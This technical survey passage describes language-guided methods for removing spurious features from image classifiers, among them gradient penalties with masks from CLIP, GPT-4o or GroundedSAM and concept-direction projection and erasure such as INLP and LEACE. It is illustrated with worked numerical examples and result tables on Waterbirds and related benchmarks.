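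The experiments also include a teacher that accepts or rejects at random. Adding varied images to a training set can improve a classifier whatever the images show, and comparison with the random teacher separates that effect from the effect of the feedback. A human teacher, however, has to judge one image pair at a time, which loses the main advantage of a phrase like "forest", that it can correct a whole training set at once.

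## How can words tell a model where not to look?

Attention guidance changes the training objective without editing the training images, so that a classifier's loss rises when its output depends on pixels it should ignore. ("Attention" here means only which pixels affect the output.) Each image needs a mask that shows the pixels to ignore. In the original 2017 version, an expert supplied the masks. Since 2022, researchers have generated them from words, using CLIP, large vision-language models or segmentation software that takes text prompts.

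### A penalty on pixels that shouldn't matter

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the loss function that several later methods use. It builds on the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. The expert's mask has a 1 for every pixel that should be irrelevant and a 0 for every other pixel. Training then minimises

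L = Σ_n [ −log p_n + λ₁ Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂S_n/∂x_nd )² ] + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here p_n is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label of image n, x_nd is the value of pixel d in that image, and A_nd is the mask's value for that pixel. S_n is the sum of the log probabilities of all classes. The first term is the cross-entropy, which ordinary training minimises. The second grows when masked pixels affect the output, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

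A four-pixel image shows the effect. Two pixels show a landbird, two show forest, and all four have the value 1. A simple classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score s. Its probability for "landbird" is p = 1 / (1 + e^−s). For this classifier, the gradient of S with respect to a pixel is the pixel's weight times (1 − 2p). The three classifiers below all give the image a score of 2, so p is 0.88 and (1 − 2p) is −0.76. The mask is 0, 0, 1, 1, and λ₁ is 1.

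| Weights (bird, bird, forest, forest) | Cross-entropy | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.13 | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

These classifiers all have the same cross-entropy loss, because each gives the right answer with the same confidence. With the penalty added, the classifier that uses only the bird has the lowest loss.

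Ross and colleagues chose not to also reward large gradients on the relevant pixels, because a confident classifier often has small gradients even for pixels that matter, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels because an expert's mask may be wrong in places. With a penalty, the classifier can still use a marked pixel if it improves accuracy enough. Images without a mask add nothing to the penalty, so an expert doesn't have to mark every image.

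The researchers first tested this on images of 5 × 5 pixels that two different rules could classify. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three pixels in the top middle all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network learned the corner rule every time they trained it. When they masked the corners, it learned the other rule and still classified the images correctly. This took masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. If every training batch included some masked images, 50 were enough.

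A second test, Decoy MNIST, uses handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depends on the digit (180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7, on a scale from 0 to 255), but in the test images it is random. Ordinary training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. With no squares in either set, it reached 96% on the test images. Ross and colleagues report that penalising the gradients in the squares overcame the problem.

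However, the penalty controls only small changes to pixels, so it can miss a classifier that counts green pixels, like the earlier one. *Right for Better Reasons* (2021) similarly objects that input gradients only approximate a classifier's decision boundary. It instead constrains influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction.

### From "a photo of a bird" to a mask

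Petryk and colleagues replaced the expert's masks with maps from CLIP. Their method, GALS (Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification), starts from two phrases, "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". For each training image, CLIP computes the similarity between the image and each phrase. Grad-CAM, a saliency method, then estimates how much each cell of a 7 × 7 grid contributed to each similarity. GALS averages the two grids and enlarges the average to the size of the image. Each cell then covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the map shows roughly where the bird is but not its outline.

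The map's values lie between 0 and 1, and high values mark relevant pixels. GALS therefore multiplies the size of each pixel's gradient by 1 minus the map's value and adds up the results to get the penalty. Suppose CLIP gives the four pixels in the example above the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3. If each gradient is proportional to the pixel's weight, the classifier that uses only the forest gets a penalty of 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 units, and the one that uses only the bird gets 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The user writes the phrases once, before training, and the finished classifier runs without CLIP.

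Petryk and colleagues compared GALS with ordinary training, with class weighting (which makes the rarer class count more) and with an Attention Branch Network (ABN), which learns its own attention map without language. They also ran the pointing game, which tests whether the most important point in an image falls on the bird. They found that point with RISE, a saliency method that covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes. RISE doesn't use gradients, so the test doesn't just repeat what GALS optimised. All figures in the table are percentages.

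| Training method | Waterbirds-95%, worst group | Waterbirds-95%, pointing game | Waterbirds-100%, worst group | Waterbirds-100%, pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.07 | 59.98 | 34.31 | 46.48 |
| Class weighting | 73.66 | 59.42 | 34.82 | 26.34 |
| ABN | 65.03 | 51.73 | 41.56 | 25.96 |
| GALS | 76.54 | 69.38 | 56.71 | 59.27 |

On Waterbirds-95%, GALS beat class weighting, the next-best method, by 2.88 points on the worst group. The scores are averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations of 2.4 points for GALS and 2.0 for class weighting. The average gain is therefore probably real, but if the scores follow bell curves, a single run with class weighting would beat a single run of GALS about one time in five.

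The gain on Waterbirds-100% is much larger, at 15.15 points over ABN. A phrase should help most here, because the training images contain no exceptions, but 56.71% is still not far above the 50% expected on every group from random guessing.

The two measures don't always improve together. On Waterbirds-100%, ABN had better worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, but its most important point fell on the bird in only about a quarter of the images, compared with almost half for ordinary training. The saliency maps therefore suggest that ABN relied less on the bird. GALS improved both measures, though its most important point still missed the bird in about four images out of ten.

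Petryk and colleagues also tested GALS on datasets with no planted spurious feature. With phrases about meat, accuracy on five kinds of red-meat dish rose from 67.39% to 71.20%. With phrases about a person, a classifier of apparent gender recognised more women (74.2%, up from 66.8%) but fewer men (79.8%, down from 83.6%), narrowing the gap from 16.8 percentage points to 5.6.

GALS relies on more information than the phrase. Petryk and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy on the Waterbirds-95% validation set, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, and used the same strength for Waterbirds-100%. They didn't need background labels for this, but they did need a set of images in which the background doesn't predict the bird. A user without such images would have to choose the strength some other way.

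### The same images and labels, with different words

The table compares the effect of the bird phrases on Waterbirds-100% with the effect of the landscape phrases in the task-switching experiment described earlier. Its figures are percent accuracy, and the averages weight the four groups equally.

| What the test measures | Ordinary training, average | GALS, average | Ordinary training, worst group | GALS, worst group |
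|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 69.83 | 79.72 | 34.31 | 56.71 |
| Recognising backgrounds | 86.75 | 88.97 | 72.90 | 80.22 |

The bird phrases raise worst-group accuracy by 22.4 points, about three times as much as the landscape phrases do. The landscape phrases have less to correct because an ordinary network already tends to rely on the background.

The words don't account for the whole difference between the two tasks. When a landbird appears over water, any answer that is right for the bird is wrong for the background. A single network can therefore average at most 75% across the two tasks, with 100% on the two groups where bird and background match and 50% on the two where they conflict. Ordinary training averages 78.3%, so its two results can't come from the same networks, even though the images, labels and learning rates were the same.

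This is probably because Petryk and colleagues relabelled the validation images as well as the test images, and so kept different networks for each task. The validation labels therefore helped to select the task. But the phrases add to this effect, because the average across the two tasks rises to 84.3% with GALS.

### When the map misses the object

GALS also depends on CLIP finding the right region. Petryk and colleagues show examples from the bird and meat datasets where CLIP's map misses the object and the trained classifier also attends to distracting parts of the image. In the four-pixel example, a misplaced map might have the values 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The penalty would then be 0.3 units for the forest classifier and 1.7 for the bird classifier, so training would favour the feature the user wanted to exclude.

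On Waterbirds-100%, a user couldn't spot this mistake from training accuracy, because a classifier that uses only the background gets every training image right. They would have to look at the maps or test the classifier on images where bird and background conflict.

Even a perfectly placed map can't separate features that share pixels, such as age and race in the earlier example. CLIP also has trouble with phrases that describe relations between objects, so a user can't always fix a poor map by adding detail to the phrase.

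### Asking a large model to judge the explanation

GALS computes its maps without checking which pixels the classifier uses. Koebler and colleagues' method, LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment (LVLM-VA), finds the regions that affect an existing classifier's output, then has a large vision-language model judge them. An expert writes a short description of each class, such as what an arthritic knee looks like, and doesn't have to mark individual images.

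The software first selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident. Koebler and colleagues assume that spurious features are easier to learn than core features and so tend to produce confident answers. On their knee X-rays, 56% of the images selected this way contained the spurious feature, compared with 25% of images chosen at random and 2% of those on which the classifier was least confident.

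For each selected image, an explanation method called DeepLIFT-SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for that image and the average output, and divides it among the pixels. Suppose the output for "healthy" is 3 units above average, with +2 from the knee joint, +2 from a hospital tag and −1 from the rest of the leg. Koebler and colleagues keep only the positive contributions, because they are looking for features that wrongly raise the score. The tag then accounts for 2 of the 4 positive units, or 50%.

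The software groups the pixels by fitting oval clusters to the locations of these positive contributions, using three clusters for digits and seven for medical images. GPT-4o, as the "Critic", receives the original image, a map of the clusters, an overlay of the two, the correct label and the expert's description. It is prompted to identify which regions belong to the class, what each cluster covers and whether each cluster is relevant. GPT-4o is then used again, as the "Judge", to turn the Critic's text into a yes or no for each cluster. The rejected clusters become the mask, and the software continues training the classifier with the Right for the Right Reasons loss, mixing the masked images with ordinary training images.

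Clustering by contribution worked better than dividing the image by its visible contents. When Koebler and colleagues instead used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects, the gain in worst-group accuracy on the knee images fell from 16 points to 11. SAM often put the tag and parts of the knee in one segment, so the Judge couldn't reject one without the other.

On a version of Decoy MNIST, LVLM-VA did almost as well as exact masks of the grey squares. As the penalty weight λ₁ increased, accuracy improved and more of the explanation fell outside the squares. But when λ₁ reached about 100,000, accuracy dropped sharply because the penalty outweighed the loss term for correct answers.

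The medical tests used two datasets:

- The skin dataset has 1,800 training images each of benign and malignant lesions. Half of the benign images show a coloured bandage, but only ten of the malignant ones do.
- The knee dataset has 1,000 training X-rays of healthy and arthritic knees. Koebler and colleagues added an "L" or "R" tag to 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones.

In both test sets, the spurious feature is equally common in the two classes. LVLM-VA significantly raised worst-group accuracy on both datasets without lowering overall accuracy. On the knee images, the gain averaged 16 points over seven training runs. Last-layer retraining didn't help on either dataset, and JTT helped slightly, but only on the skin images.

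Another baseline, SUBG, discards images until all groups are the same size. It beat LVLM-VA on the worst group of the knee dataset but lost a lot of overall accuracy, probably because the smallest groups leave it with so few images. Only ten malignant images show bandages, so SUBG can keep about 40 of the 3,600 skin images, and it can keep about 50 of the 1,000 knee images. LVLM-VA uses all the images and doesn't need to know which ones contain the spurious feature. The comparison therefore favours LVLM-VA most when exceptions are rare, and SUBG would probably do better with a few hundred of them.

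The same kind of description worked as an instruction to ignore one thing in the knee dataset but to use only one thing in the skin dataset. On the knee images, the Critic usually rejected only the cluster with the tag, because it couldn't identify which parts of the knee mattered. On the skin images, it rejected everything except the lesion, including clusters with no bandage. This second approach can also remove spurious features that nobody has noticed, such as faint shadows, but it is safe only when the description covers everything that matters.

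Koebler and colleagues also compared several models as Critic and Judge on the knee images. Verdict accuracy is the share of rejected clusters that contain part of the tag, so it doesn't count tags the models missed.

| Critic and Judge | Verdict accuracy | Gain on the worst group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 ± 2 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 ± 6 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 ± 9 |

GPT-5 never rejected a cluster that lacked a hospital tag, and it cost half as much per word of input as GPT-4o, so recognising a tag is no longer the hard part. GPT-4o-mini's result is more surprising. Most of the clusters it rejected contained no tag, yet worst-group accuracy still rose by 9 points. Its correct judgements may have been enough to produce this gain. Or smaller gradients may help wherever they occur, since Ross and colleagues note that penalising gradients on all pixels can improve performance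 on new data. Testing masks made from randomly chosen clusters would help to separate these explanations.

In a user study, 18 people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging agreed with 88% of the cluster choices. In 86% of cases, they found the classifier's explanations closer to their expectations after correction. This supports the method's use of common-sense distinctions, such as between a tag and a knee, but it is weak evidence about finer medical judgements, which doctors would need to assess.

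In their preprint, Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's knowledge may be too tacit to describe. They add that a feature that is spurious in one context may matter in another, so a description that works for one task can't simply be reused for the next.

### Naming the parts of the object

Text-prompted segmentation gives sharper masks than CLIP's 7 × 7 grid. Like the software that outlined dogs for ASPIRE, GroundedSAM outlines whatever matches a phrase, such as "long beak". *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses it to correct vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together.

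In the CFT system, GPT-4o-mini writes the phrases, so a person doesn't have to. It proposes visual concepts for each ImageNet category, and GroundedSAM searches for them in 30 images of that category. The system drops any concept that appears in fewer than 15% of the images, which leaves 1,852 concepts for 500 categories, or just under four per category. For each training image, the mask covers every area where GroundedSAM finds one of the concepts.

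CFT then adjusts the network's relevance map, which assigns each patch a value Φ between 0 and 1. The two main terms of its loss are

L_concept = average of −log Φ over patches inside the mask

L_non-concept = average of −log(1 − Φ) over patches outside it

A background patch with a relevance of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the second average before division by the number of patches, but only 0.11 if its relevance falls to 0.1. Unlike Ross and colleagues, Elisha and colleagues also reward relevance inside the mask. They use a method that distributes the whole output score among the patches, so there is still relevance to distribute when the network is confident. A third term keeps the network's answers close to its original ones. Training uses only 1,500 images, three from each of the 500 categories.

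In one experiment, Elisha and colleagues replaced the concept masks with masks of the whole object. The table shows percent accuracy for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer.

| Test images | Before correction | Whole-object masks | Concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 81.53 | 80.25 | 82.57 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that earlier models got wrong) | 16.09 | 24.12 | 26.05 |
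| ObjectNet (unusual poses, backgrounds and viewpoints) | 35.12 | 41.70 | 42.29 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and sculptures) | 33.81 | 35.95 | 36.69 |

Elisha and colleagues take this as evidence that concepts guide a network better than whole objects do. Concept masks scored higher on every test and avoided the small loss on ordinary ImageNet images. But whole-object masks gave about 80% of the gain on ImageNet-A and 90% of the gain on ObjectNet. Prompting GroundedSAM with just the category's name gave nearly the same results as the object masks, so one word per category could be enough to get most of the improvement on these two test sets.

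Another experiment removed one part of the loss at a time. Removing the term that suppresses relevance outside the mask lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.11% to 19.14%, while removing the term that rewards relevance inside the mask left it at 24.10%. Almost all of the benefit on this test set therefore comes from telling the network where not to look. On ObjectNet, removing either term changed accuracy by less than a point, so either one was enough on its own.

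The size of the overall gain is less certain. The project page for *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* lists an improvement from 33.26% to 54.28% on ObjectNet and from 30.26% to 48.47% on ImageNet-R. These gains of 21 and 18 points are far larger than the 7 and 3 points in the table above, although both describe ViT-B with the same method. In the paper's main results, four networks also have almost identical scores on ObjectNet after correction, between 53.89% and 54.28%. The smaller gains are safer to rely on, especially since they are close to those in a separate comparison by category, where accuracy on ObjectNet rose by an average of 6.1 points for categories used in the correction and 6.5 points for the others.

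The type of explanation seems to matter more than the choice between concepts and objects. On images with rotated objects, CFT raised ViT-B's accuracy from 40.26% to 52.15%. RobustViT, an earlier method that adjusts relevance maps with hand-annotated object masks, reached 51.69%. The Right for the Right Reasons loss, which uses input gradients, reached only 44.83%. This fits Elisha and colleagues' argument that input gradients are often unstable in vision transformers. They also found this loss sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

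Segmentation fails when a phrase describes nothing visible. GPT-4o-mini occasionally proposed concepts such as "aggressive behaviour" for a lion, and GroundedSAM returned no mask for them. GroundedSAM was also less likely to find parts that covered less than 2% of the image, such as the beak of a distant bird. For medical and satellite images, Elisha and colleagues recommend a specialised language model or a list of concepts from experts.

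A more basic difficulty is that nobody tells CFT which features are spurious. Elisha and colleagues want masks to include useful context, and their example is water, which can help a network recognise a duck. But on Waterbirds, the user wants the classifier to ignore water. If a language model suggested "water" for ducks, the mask would include the spurious feature, and the loss would reward the network for using it. A person can prevent this by removing the word from the list, but only if they know it is a problem.

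### When the feature has no pixels of its own

Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, let the user name the distraction as well as the object. They use WeCLIP+, a segmentation model built on CLIP. For Decoy MNIST, they give it the word "digit" for the foreground and words such as "corner patch" for the background. Naming the patch helps WeCLIP+ separate it from the digit. Training first adjusts only where the classifier's saliency falls and then adds the classification loss.

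The method was also tested on ColoredMNIST, where each digit has its own colour in the training images and the test images reverse the colours. A mask of the whole digit can't separate its colour from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels. The table shows percent accuracy on the test images. Concept distillation trains a classifier with sets of example images that represent a concept.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST | ColoredMNIST |
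|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8 | 0.1 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 99.0 | 0.1 |
| Concept distillation | 98.9 | 50.9 |
| Learning to Look | 96.2 | 64.9 |

On Decoy MNIST, using words gave nearly the same accuracy as using exact masks, with no marking by hand. On ColoredMNIST, the Right for the Right Reasons loss made no difference, but Yang and colleagues' method did better than every method they compared it with.

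Yang and colleagues' success on ColoredMNIST probably doesn't come from the words alone. Before training, they reduced each map to a thin band around the digit's edge, to steer the classifier towards shape. The word "digit" locates the figure, but the researchers chose to keep only its edge because they already knew that colour was the problem. The band makes shape easier to use, but its pixels are coloured too, so the classifier can still use colour. It misclassified about a third of the test digits.

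## How can words remove a feature from a model's internal representation?

Masks can't separate features that share the same pixels, such as a digit's colour and shape, but embeddings might, because a network can store the two features along different directions. If a phrase identifies one of those directions, simple arithmetic can remove that direction from every embedding, without masks or retraining.

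### From a phrase to a direction

A concept direction is a direction in embedding space along which the presence of a named feature increases. CLIP can embed phrases, so the embedding of "forest" can serve as a rough concept direction. *Text2Concept* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues) follows the usual practice of inserting the phrase into many templates, such as "a photo of {}", and averaging the embeddings of the resulting sentences. This makes the direction depend less on any one wording.

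A network trained without text has no embeddings for phrases. Text2Concept gets around this by passing ImageNet pictures through both the network and CLIP. It then fits a matrix A and an offset c so that A g + c comes as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same picture, where g is the network's own embedding. If t is CLIP's vector for the phrase, the dot product between t and a mapped picture is

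t · (A g + c) = (Aᵀt) · g + t · c

The last term is the same for every picture, so Aᵀt is a concept direction in the network's own space. Moayeri and colleagues make their comparisons in CLIP's space. They found it less effective to train a second map from CLIP's space back to the network's.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the method with an ordinary ImageNet network on RIVAL10, a set of photographs with 28 annotated attributes. The method used no attribute labels. Similarity to the phrases predicted the attributes with an AUROC of 0.8, which means that a picture with an attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time. They used their directions to explain models, which requires less precision than deleting a feature. A forest direction that points partly towards birds can still rank forest pictures well, especially if birds and forests often appear together.

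Concept activation vectors, introduced by Kim and colleagues in 2018, don't need CLIP. An engineer collects pictures with and without the concept and fits a plane that separates their embeddings. The concept's direction is perpendicular to this plane. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) instead generates the concept pictures with Stable Diffusion, using the concept's name as the prompt, and uses pictures of other concepts as the contrast. A generated picture of a bed probably shows a bedroom too, so the direction for "bed" may also include other features of bedrooms.

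Their system, DISC, uses these directions to find spurious concepts. It divides the training images into several subsets and computes how training on each subset would change the classifier's last layer along each concept direction. The effect of a cat's shape should be similar in every subset, but the effect of beds should vary, because only some cats are on beds. DISC treats concepts whose effect varies widely as spurious. It then blends pictures of beds into images of dogs, so that a bed no longer indicates a cat.

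Wu and colleagues report that DISC improved on the best earlier methods by 7.5% on an object recognition task and 9.6% on a skin-lesion task. They acknowledge that DISC couldn't tell the cat feature from the bed feature if every cat were on a bed. DISC also never deletes a direction from the embedding, so its results don't show whether deletion works.

### Deleting the direction

Let t be a concept direction scaled to length 1. Any embedding x is the sum of a multiple of t and a remainder at right angles to t. If the multiple is k, then (x − kt) · t = 0. Because t · t = 1, this gives k = x · t. Subtracting that part leaves

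x' = x − (x · t) t

This operation is a projection. In the earlier example, "forest" had the embedding (0, 2), so t is (0, 1). The warbler among trees had the embedding (3, 4), and its dot product with t is 4, so subtracting 4t leaves (3, 0). The gull over the sea goes from (12, 5) to (12, 0). Neither picture now has any similarity to "forest". If several directions are at right angles to one another, subtracting the part along each deletes them all.

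A linear classifier with weights w gives the projected picture the score

w · x' = w · x − (x · t)(w · t) = (w − (w · t) t) · x

Projecting every picture therefore has the same effect on the scores as projecting the classifier's weights once. When CLIP classifies pictures by their similarity to class names, the text embeddings of those names are the weights. An engineer can edit these few embeddings and leave the pictures alone, although rescaling the edited embeddings to length 1 changes the scores slightly. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang et al., 2023) uses prompts that describe a bias to find the directions to project out of the text embeddings.

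### How well do text directions work in CLIP?

RoboShot uses pairs of phrases to edit the image embeddings. On Waterbirds, the difference between the embeddings of "water background" and "land background" defines a harmful direction, and the difference between "waterbird" and "landbird" defines a helpful one. RoboShot subtracts each image embedding's component along the harmful direction and adds its component along the helpful one. Taking differences cancels what the two phrases in a pair have in common, including most of the gap between text and image embeddings.

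In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) reran RoboShot on CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2. They also tested DIAL, which uses a sparse autoencoder to break each embedding into a larger set of features and removes those that match a prompt such as "water background". Neither method uses labelled pictures for the task. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. For the "people" dataset, they pasted cut-out photographs of men and women onto pictures of construction sites and kitchens.

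| Dataset and network | Unchanged | RoboShot | DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 51.3 | 58.0 | 59.7 |
| Waterbirds, CLIP (ConvNeXt) | 47.2 | 59.2 | 64.9 |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP 2 | 50.9 | 54.8 | 56.4 |
| People, CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 48.3 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| People, SigLIP 2 | 64.2 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

RoboShot helped in all five cases, by 3 to 12 points, and average accuracy also rose slightly each time. This is a useful gain from a few phrases, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still below 60%, where random guessing would give 50%. The figures come from researchers who were comparing RoboShot with their own method, so more careful tuning might improve them.

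### When the direction is slightly wrong

Projection works perfectly when t is exactly the direction of the feature. A text embedding is unlikely to be that accurate, and even a moderate error can damage a classifier that had no flaw.

Suppose bird shape has the direction (1, 0) and trees have the direction (0, 1). The phrase "trees" gives an imperfect direction, t = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine with the true tree direction is 0.8. The classifier already ignores the trees because it uses only the first coordinate, so its response is 1 to the bird and 0 to the trees.

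For the trees, x · t is 0.8, and the projection gives

(0, 1) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.48, 0.36)

For the bird, x · t is 0.6, and the projection gives

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The classifier still uses the first coordinate, so the correction reduces its response to the bird from 1 to 0.64 and changes its score for the trees to −0.48, which makes trees count as evidence against a landbird.

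The toy classifier from the beginning of the report shows how this affects whole pictures. In it, b is +1 for a landbird, f is +1 for a forest, and a positive score means "landbird".

| Picture | Score before projection: b | Score after projection: 0.64b − 0.48f |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird in forest | 1 | 0.16 |
| Landbird on water | 1 | 1.12 |
| Waterbird on water | −1 | −0.16 |
| Waterbird in forest | −1 | −1.12 |

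The classifier still gets all four kinds of picture right, but the two common kinds are now close to the boundary. A blurred landbird in a forest, with b at only 0.3, scored 0.3 before the projection and −0.29 after it, so the classifier now mislabels it as a waterbird.

A classifier that does rely on trees can end up even worse. The same projection turns its score from b + 2f into −0.32b + 0.24f, which gives the wrong answer for all four kinds of picture. Retraining the last layer would reverse the signs, but the score would still mix the bird with the trees, because with only two coordinates, every classifier on the projected embeddings has to use some multiple of 0.8b − 0.6f. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, so a retrained layer may find other evidence of the bird.

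A more accurate direction reduces the damage, but slowly. If t has a cosine of c with the true direction of the trees, and all of its error points towards the bird, the clean classifier's response becomes c² to the bird and −c√(1 − c²) to the trees. When c is 0.95, these are 0.90 and −0.30. When c is 0.99, the response to the trees is still −0.14.

### Why fitted directions lean towards the object

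Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that fitting the direction to labelled pictures, instead of taking it from a phrase, often doesn't remove the error. Many removal methods train a classifier, called a probing classifier or probe, to detect a concept from a network's embeddings, then use its weights as the concept direction.

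Their proof concerns a case that should be easy for the probe. The concept and the main task have separate coordinates, and the concept's coordinates alone are enough to detect it with 100% accuracy. The probe can still put weight on the main task's coordinates, because training favours a large margin, the distance between the boundary and the closest examples.

The following numerical example shows how this happens. Each embedding has a bird coordinate followed by a tree coordinate, and the probe must distinguish forest from water.

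| Picture | Embedding | Margin with probe (0, 1) | Margin with probe (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird in forest | (0.75, 1) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Waterbird on water | (−0.75, −1) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Waterbird in forest | (−0.75, 3) | 3 | 1.95 |
| Landbird on water | (0.75, −3) | 3 | 1.95 |

Both probes classify every background correctly. The probe (0, 1) uses only the trees, and its smallest margin is 1. The probe (0.6, 0.8) has a smallest margin of 1.25, the largest possible on these pictures, so training produces this probe. It is the same direction that damaged the clean classifier above. Using the bird coordinate helps because the pictures whose backgrounds are hardest to classify all follow the usual pattern. It reduces the margins of the exceptions, but their backgrounds are so obvious that those margins are still at least 1.25.

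Kumar and colleagues checked this on language models, using iterative null-space projection (INLP). INLP trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats until a probe can no longer detect the concept. They started with classifiers trained on texts that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. Ideally, removing the concept would have left these classifiers unchanged. But on a dataset of sentence pairs, where the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never", accuracy eventually fell to the level of random guessing at every strength of correlation they tried between the concept and the label, and stayed higher only when the two were uncorrelated.

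Stopping removal early doesn't solve the problem. In a test on synthetic data, a classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to remove was sentence length. With a correlation setting of 0.8, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh removal step. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before removal began.

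These results also undermine a common test of whether a model uses a concept, which is to remove the concept and see whether accuracy falls. In the worked example, the response to the bird falls by about a third even though the classifier never used the trees. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking any removal method by applying it to a classifier that doesn't use the concept and making sure the classifier doesn't start to use the concept.

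### Erasing every linear trace

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces INLP's repeated steps with a single formula. The formula changes the embeddings as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the concept from them. Erasing the trees this way therefore meets one of this report's earlier definitions of "ignore".

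When birds and backgrounds are correlated, however, a linear classifier can use the bird to help predict the background. Suppose that 90% of forest pictures show landbirds and 90% of water pictures show waterbirds. Then b averages 0.8 in forest pictures and −0.8 in water pictures, while f averages 1 and −1. A weighted sum of b and f has the same average for both backgrounds only if it is a multiple of b − 0.8f, so a linear classifier can use only b − 0.8f after erasure.

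This gives a landbird in a forest a score of 0.2 and a landbird over water a score of 1.8. Waterbirds get −0.2 over water and −1.8 in forests. As in the earlier example, the classifier is least certain about the kinds of pictures that were most common in training. But here the direction was correct and the erasure worked exactly as intended.

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in a vision model. They trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which 50% to 90% of the birds matched their backgrounds, erased the background from the embeddings, and trained a new linear classifier on the result. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. RLACE is another erasure method, which trains a projection so that a probe can't detect the concept.

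| Birds that match their background | Ordinary training | INLP | LEACE | RLACE | Joint estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.3 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| 60% | 85.2 | 88.5 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| 70% | 83.6 | 85.2 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 88.0 |
| 80% | 81.7 | 81.0 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 88.8 |
| 90% | 72.4 | 71.8 | 61.1 | 57.4 | 87.8 |

Erasure did no harm when birds and backgrounds were uncorrelated, but then there was nothing to correct. It helped a little when the correlation was weak. At 90% correlation, where a correction would be most useful, LEACE lowered worst-group accuracy by 11 points and RLACE by 15, compared with no correction.

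The results for each group suggest why. At 90%, ordinary training scored 98.4% and 92.0% on the two groups with the usual background, and 77.5% and 72.9% on the two with the unusual one. LEACE scored 61.1% and 78.6% on the usual backgrounds and 91.1% and 95.4% on the unusual ones. The classifier still used the background, but it now treated the usual background as evidence against the bird, as the score b − 0.8f predicts.

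### Finding the bird and the background together

The last column of the table shows a solution from Holstege and colleagues. Their method, joint subspace estimation, looks for the bird's directions at the same time as the background's, and assumes that the two sets are at right angles. It works as follows:

1. Fit one linear classifier for the background and another for the bird, and require their weights to be at right angles.
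2. Set aside the bird direction and fit both classifiers again on what remains. Continue until no useful bird direction is left.
3. Keep the background direction from the final fit, which is now at right angles to every bird direction found so far.
4. Delete that background direction from the original embeddings and start again, until no useful background direction is left.

A direction counts as part of the background only if it predicts the background better than always guessing the more common background does, and better than it predicts the bird. INLP uses only the first rule, so it can keep deleting directions that mainly describe the bird.

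In the two-coordinate example, choosing (0.6, 0.8) for the trees would force the bird's direction to be (0.8, −0.6). That direction gives a landbird in a forest a score of only 0.2, while (1, 0) gives it a score of 1. The poor fit for the bird pushes the pair towards (1, 0) for the bird and (0, 1) for the trees.

On Waterbirds, joint estimation kept worst-group accuracy at about 88% at every strength of correlation. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.9% with no correlation to 74.4% with a 90% correlation, but this was still at least 5 points better than ordinary training. On sentence pairs, joint estimation did about as well as LEACE and RLACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect this is because the language model mixed the two concepts during training.

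Joint estimation needs bird and background labels for every picture it uses. A user with those labels could also run Group DRO, and Holstege and colleagues describe their results as competitive with it. CLIP could provide the background labels from a phrase, as it does in Clarify, but the experiments didn't test how CLIP's mistakes would affect the method.

### Training the background out of the network

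Kumar and colleagues suggest instead making pairs of examples that differ only in the concept and training the model to represent both the same way. Zaazou and Thomas do something similar with pictures of birds. Their method, Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), changes the network before it learns the final task.

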